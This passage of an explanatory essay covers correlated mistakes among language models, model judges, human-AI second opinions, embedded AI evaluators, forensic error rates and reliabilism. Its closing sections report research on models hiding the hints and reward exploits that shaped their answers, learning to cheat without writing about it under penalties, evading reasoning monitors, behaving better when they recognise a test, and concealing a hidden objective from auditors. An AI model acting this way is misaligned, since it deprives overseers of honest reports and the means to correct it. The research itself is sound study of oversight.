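The CV experiment shows how this correlation could affect job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and 20 independent experts would have rejected them too. But if one model misjudges an applicant, other firms' models may make the same mistake.

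### Models as graders

Shared mistakes also distort the scores models give each other. When a model grades an answer without a key, it can only compare it with the answer it would have given, so it marks any mistake it would have made as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

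Leaderboards that use a model judge often leave the judge out of the ranking to prevent favouritism. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with an answer key, Llama got 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

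Across all the judges, each gave models whose mistakes resembled its own higher marks than their accuracy warranted, regardless of who had built them. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Users of a model judge can test it on a sample of questions with known answers and correct its scores, but they have to repeat this for every model it grades.

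### Looking for independence

Buying the second model from another developer helps less than one might expect. On the four-choice questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy made a much larger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Two companies may also be selling the same model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly said the models were related.

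A second opinion seems to add more when it comes from a checker that works differently from the first. In the London study, two human readers together flagged 15.4 per cent of the interval cancers before arbitration, while a human reader and the AI system together flagged 32.4 per cent, counting any case that at least one of the pair flagged. The pair with AI also flagged more healthy women, 11.8 per cent instead of 8.7, but this increase was much smaller. The AI system evidently picked up some signs of cancer that human readers tend to miss.

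Differences between models can also be useful in training. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's answers and often outperforms it. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models and found that the stronger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from the weaker model's. They suggest that each model had learned things the other hadn't.

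The checker may also have information that the first judge lacked. In London the arbitrators could look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI system did not analyse. They said the earlier images affected their decision in most cases that had them. Seeing these images must have helped them dismiss many false alarms, but it may also have led them to dismiss early cancers that had not visibly changed.

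### Can a weaker judge review a stronger one?

A proof checker such as Lean can verify proofs it could never have found, because checking each step takes no insight. For other kinds of work, reviewers need another way to make checking easier than producing the work. One proposal is to have two strong models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Khan and colleagues tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one, and weaker models acting as judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent. However, these judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply in quotations checked by a program, so they were in a better position than a judge who can't follow the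 argument itself.

People who work alongside a stronger system do not automatically benefit from it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The doctors evidently disregarded, or never obtained, much of the help the model could have provided. The trial is limited evidence about today's doctors and models, but it shows that a person with the final say can lose most of a system's advantage.

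In London, arbitration similarly reduced the share of interval cancers flagged in the AI group from 32.4 to 8.8 per cent, not much above the 5.9 per cent for two human readers. The arbitrators overruled the AI system's correct recall of 93 women with cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's location, the system had marked only the wrong places, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. They also correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Most studies of AI in screening could not have detected this loss of correct recalls. Of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, 11 simulated AI's effect on past cases, which usually means assuming how an arbitrator would respond.

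A weaker reviewer can still be useful if someone else settles the disagreements. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a reviewer notices 30 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly objects to 38 correct answers. If the reviewer's verdict is final, and every objection to a wrong answer leads to the right one, the number of correct answers falls to 942. If a slower but reliable check settles the 68 objections, it rises to 980. The slower check is then needed for only 68 answers instead of 1,000, though 20 mistakes remain.

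### Whether reviewers keep up

AI can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

A constant share of reversed changes is mildly reassuring, but when the number of changes doubles, so does the number of reversals. Reversals also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. If hurried reviewers let through a larger number of subtle flaws, such as security holes that nobody has exploited yet, the share could stay flat for a long time. A firm could learn more by planting faults in a few proposed changes to a copy of the code that never reaches customers, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

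In screening, AI removed much of the routine reading but added to the harder work of arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI in London cut the number of human readings by 46 per cent, after allowing for women whose images the system couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 22 per cent at the centre that already arbitrated every recall and by 142 per cent at the one that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would still fall by 36 to 44 per cent if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Cancer was rare in arbitration too, since about 93 per cent of all the arbitrated cases were women without it.

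Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their opinion worth having. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI became routine, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Because the study compared two periods, some other change between them may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes should have them do some examinations without AI and score those separately.

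### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outsiders who test a finished AI model see little of how its developer trained it or what staff noticed along the way. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

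OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed on a scope of work with each of four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. One assessor should be more likely to catch what another misses, provided that their scopes overlap. If each examines a different part of the company's work, no part gets a second opinion. METR works at both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about each.

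The right to redact matters most when the finding is confidential, for example if an assessor discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Readers of the published report would then need to know at least that something was missing and who had removed it. A request for delay is weaker than a power to impose one, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

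## Whether stated reasons add anything to a good record

Assessors inside an AI company can count how often a model misbehaves, and they can also ask it why. Courts have long dealt with both kinds of evidence, and they usually insist on reasons. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that police who stop someone on the street must point to "specific and articulable facts" and cannot rely on a hunch. But American courts also accept alerts from drug dogs, which can't give reasons, and for more than a century they have accepted fingerprint evidence from examiners who can't fully explain how they decide.

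### Fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner compares a partial or smudged print from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person and judges whether the same finger left both. The examiner can point to places where ridges end or fork, but American examiners have no fixed standard for how many matching points are enough or how much distortion to excuse. For most of the method's history, examiners called it infallible without having measured their errors.

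PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, explained how to show that such a method works. Scientists can check each step of an objective method, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, separately. Nobody has specified the steps of a subjective method, so the council proposed treating it as a "black box" in the examiner's head. Researchers give many examiners many cases with known answers and count the mistakes. The council said that experience, certification and agreement among colleagues could not replace a measured error rate. It also wanted each examiner to take such tests, because a method that works for most people may fail for some.

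DNA testing had shown why this was necessary. By 2016, it had exonerated 342 defendants, many of them convicted partly on faulty expert testimony. In one FBI study, the bureau's examiners had found 80 pairs of hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, but DNA tests showed that in nine of those pairs the hairs came from different people.

The main fingerprint study is *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011). They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Many of the non-matching pairs were lookalikes found by searching an FBI database. Examiners declared a false match only six times, but they wrongly ruled out 7.5 per cent of the true matches, and 85 per cent of examiners made this second mistake at least once. Leaving out inconclusive answers, PCAST put the rate of false matches at six in 3,628, or 1 in 604.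 With so few false matches, the true rate could plausibly be twice as high.

| Evidence | Estimated rate of false matches | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (FBI study) | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints (Miami-Dade police study) | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Bullets and cartridge cases (Ames Laboratory study) | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Bite marks (several studies) | Typically over 1 in 10 | |

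Most of the false matches in the Miami-Dade study may have been clerical errors, though a clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison. The council accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method on this evidence, but not bite-mark analysis or firearms analysis, which had only one well-designed study behind it.

A jury that hears "1 in 604" also needs to know how many comparisons the examiner made. If a computer search suggests 20 people, none of whom left the print, and the examiner compares them all, the chance of at least one false match is about 3 per cent (1 − (603/604)²⁰), assuming independent errors.

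A second examiner would help a good deal. No two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false match, so an independent second reading would have exposed all six. In a retest reported a year later, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of their old pairs again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their matches and 90.1 per cent of their exclusions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". They repeated 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions but none of the four false matches that came up again. (Four is too few to show much, because even if each error had a 50 per cent chance of recurring, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none did.) Examiners were also less consistent on pairs they had rated difficult, so they could give some warning of when to doubt their decisions, even if they could not fully explain them.

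The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria without showing that scientists accepted them, and had not said how many studies a method would need. The second complaint has some merit. But PCAST (2017) replied that none of its critics had proposed another way to establish that a subjective method works. Some had compared forensic examiners to doctors, who often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence forbids them to follow a hunch.

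The council also found a problem with the reasons examiners give. FBI scientists had shown that examiners often change the features they marked on a crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's print. The matching points in the final report may therefore be partly a result of the conclusion they are supposed to support. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and detained him for two weeks. Two more FBI examiners and one appointed by the court agreed with the match, but Spanish police then identified another man. An international committee blamed the error partly on confirmation bias. The council recommended that examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's print.

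### A dog's alert

In 2006 William Wheetley, a police officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because of an expired number plate. Harris was visibly nervous and refused a search, so Wheetley walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck. Aldo signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches, which are ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect. While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

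Florida's supreme court ruled that training and a certificate were not enough to prove a drug dog reliable, and that the state should also produce the dog's record in the field, including false alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that when a dog misses drugs, the officer usually doesn't search the car, so nobody finds out. When a search after an alert finds nothing, the dog may still have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A controlled test avoids both problems because the tester knows what is hidden. A court can therefore presume that an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog or the dog has recently done well in training. The defendant may still challenge the quality of the tests or argue that the handler cued the dog.

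Kagan was right that field records are misleading, but unlike a certificate, they contain evidence of how often a dog's alerts are right in practice. Suppose a certified dog signals at 95 per cent of cars with drugs and 5 per cent of cars without. If 100 of every 1,000 cars it sniffs contain drugs, it will signal at 95 of those and 45 of the others, so 68 per cent of its alerts will be right. If only 20 contain drugs, it will signal at 19 of those and 49 of the others, and 28 per cent of its alerts will be right. A judge deciding whether an alert justifies a search needs this percentage and cannot work it out from the dog's test scores alone.

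A certificate rules out cueing by the handler only if the handler took the test without knowing where the drugs were. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer had 18 dogs and their handlers each make eight searches in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. In half the searches, the researchers told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the target scent. Handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of the 144 searches. In the searches with paper, they reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere, and the paper influenced where alerts occurred more than food and toys hidden to tempt the dogs did.

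Critics of the study objected that the handlers had been led to expect targets and so felt pressure to report something. They also pointed out that the study used no real targets, so it could not show how well the dogs would have found them. The researchers recorded what handlers called out, so they couldn't tell whether a handler had cued the dog or had reported an alert that never happened. This difference matters to a trainer who wants to correct the fault, but it hardly matters to a driver whose car the police search. A certifier who leaves some rooms empty and tells the handler nothing would catch either fault.

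### Whether reliability is enough

Kagan's argument resembles *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain that process. Its best-known defender is Alvin Goldman, who recommended that laypeople judge experts by their track records. Robert Brandom tested the view on chick sexers in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998). He had heard that sexers believe they use sight but really rely on smell, which is hard to reconcile with their results on photographs.

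Brandom accepted that a chick sexer who can't give reasons may still know that a chick is male. But someone else has to reason from "the sexer says it's male" to "it's male". The hatchery owner can defend that step by citing the sexer's test results, so the person who relies on the expert supplies the reasons. Brandom thought that this could work only as an exception. If nobody in a community could give reasons for anything, their calls would be like those of a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things, which responds reliably but has no beliefs about colour.

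Brandom also argued that whether someone is reliable depends on which cases one counts. Goldman had imagined a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The driver is bad at recognising barns within the district but excellent across the whole country, where barn fronts are rare. Brandom saw no objective way to choose which area to count. In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Zalabardo (2017) replies that an account of knowledge based on conditional probabilities can withstand this argument.

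The difficulty is also practical. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, give the example of dragonflies, which find water by how it polarises light and so land in pools of oil, which polarise it more strongly. Expert bird-watchers can be misled in a similar way. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird. None of the experts recognised its general look because the bird, a very common species, had lost its tail.

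Reasons might therefore add something to a record by showing whether it will hold in new cases. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, looks for that assurance in other evidence. He defends *computational reliabilism*, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it, even if nobody can trace how. A reliable system must tend to be right over an appropriate range of cases. Durán does not treat a good record as proof of this, and says people should judge it from three kinds of indicator: the system's technical performance, the quality of the science built into it, and how well its results survive scrutiny by other researchers. He does not say exactly how to weigh them.

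Durán's main example is a program that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 at separating the two groups in a set of about 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, so a facial measurement can't justify calling anyone a criminal, however well the program scores. He also thinks examining the program would not help, because this would show only how it computed its answers.

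Stated reasons do seem to add something to a good record. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples appeared to be smiling slightly. If the program was detecting smiles, its score would fall sharply on photographs of smiling suspects, and someone who could see which features it used might have predicted this in advance.

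In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that people want transparency mostly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that other signs can replace it. Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they don't follow because medical boards test doctors and can take away their licences. Ross would allow an opaque AI system to make ethically significant decisions only if no transparent method could do the job as well, and if the benefits of success outweighed the downsides of failing and of not attempting the task. She emphasises that refusing to use such systems can also harm people, for example by depriving them of better forecasts of extreme weather.

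Her suggestions for replacing medicine's long history of certification are less convincing. One is to measure an AI system's experience in *epochs*, the number of times it has gone through its training data. But a system that has read the same data 1,000 times has not faced 1,000 new cases. Another is to build several independent models and trust the answers they agree on. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share mistakes, so agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained doctors.

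In some situations nobody can give an adequate explanation in the time available. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*, and tries them one at a time until reaching a shared one from which to build. On average this takes

*N*/(*K* + 1)

steps. An explainer with 1,000 concepts needs ten steps if the listener shares 99 of them, but 100 steps if the listener shares nine. Both may sensibly give up before then, even if they are honest and want to succeed, and the listener must then decide whether to trust the explainer. Real explainers can often guess what a listener knows, so the model probably exaggerates the difficulty. Truong and colleagues also warn that language models can offer persuasive but false explanations, which may lead people to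 stop asking for genuine ones.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable record can justify believing an opaque system's output. They object to using that output to decide what happens to people, as when a court considers a computer-generated risk score when deciding whether to release a prisoner. They argue that such a decision also needs moral justification, which means the prisoner must be able to contest it and some person must be accountable for it. A prisoner can't argue with the risk model or give it information about circumstances that it has no way to take into account.

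The demand for reasons holds even if the system is very accurate. Suppose a lender's program makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer, but rejects one applicant because their file contains somebody else's debt. The program's record doesn't help that applicant, who needs to know that the debt caused the rejection in order to correct the file. In this case, giving a reason also makes the decision more accurate, because the applicant knows the debt isn't theirs and the lender does not.

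European law gives people some right to such reasons. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can find this out by changing an entry and rerunning the program, so it could meet this part of its duty without understanding how the program works.

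Accountability may be harder to provide. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they can't check, not just rely on them as they would on an instrument, because a colleague can betray them by faking results. Scientists who use an instrument they don't understand trust the people who built it and understand it. With many AI systems, not even the builders fully understand how the system reaches its results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the results. Koskinen grants that an earlier version of Durán's reliabilism described scientists' practice well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

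However, people can answer for a result without understanding how they reached it. Chick sexers who could not explain their calls still paid for their mistakes, and an AI company could guarantee an error rate and compensate people its system harmed. A guarantee would answer only part of Koskinen's objection, because opaque systems may also choose between competing values, and nobody can vouch for choices they don't know the system is making.

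Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, places responsibility on the people who use such systems in medicine and war. Wood compares them to dog handlers, who cannot fully predict a dog's behavior but remain responsible for what happens when they work with it. The comparison also suggests a weakness, because if handlers report alerts where they expect them, a soldier who expects a target may read a doubtful output from a targeting system the same way.

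### Whether people give their real reasons

Stated reasons are of little use, as evidence or to the person affected, if they did not produce the decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right (12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent). No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

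In another experiment, some participants memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. They were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide", but explained that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible cause of their own behaviour from general knowledge, as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual cause. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same causes as the participants reported.

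Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the comparison was unfair to the participants. Experimenters can see an effect of position by comparing many shoppers, but each shopper made only one choice. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers may also have been telling the truth about their reasons. Someone who examines the stockings from left to right, and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse, will tend to choose a pair on the right while judging only by quality. The shoppers would still have been unaware that the order mattered.

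Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that reports are more trustworthy when people think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Fingerprint examiners are advised, for similar reasons, to write down what they see before making the comparison.

### What models write before they answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer by planting an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per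 cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

The same researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn a reward for wrong answers by exploiting a planted flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

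Models can also give misleading reasons without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of contradictory pattern on 13 per cent of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length.

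The low rates of admitting to hints may understate how much a model's written reasoning can reveal, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. In 2025, the evaluators at METR repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore probably better for catching an elaborate plan than a simple bias, such as favouring applicants with familiar surnames.

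Even this advantage depends on how the developer trains the model. In an experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but this did not mean that the model was taking fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

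Other factors may make models better at hiding their intentions. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies what a model is doing by examining the numbers inside it, without relying on what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like that of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, its explanation was plausible but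 apparently wrong.

The researchers could test their own explanations by altering internal signals and checking whether the output changed as they predicted. Biederman and Shiffrar had likewise tested their account of chick sexing by checking whether novices could learn the skill from a minute's instruction. But Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

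Newer work suggests that the parts of a model may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. These findings should make it easier to check whether a lending model, for example, is using a concept such as ethnicity that its written reasons leave out. Such a check would not by itself explain a decision, which may depend on thousands of neurons acting together.

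Interpretability can also help show whether a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of their tests. Its good behaviour in those tests had therefore depended partly on signals that might be absent in ordinary use.

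Claims about a model's internals also need tests with known answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal this. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its internals and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not. The training data also helped, so the three teams' success was not due to interpretability alone, and four teams examining one model are far too few to establish an error rate.
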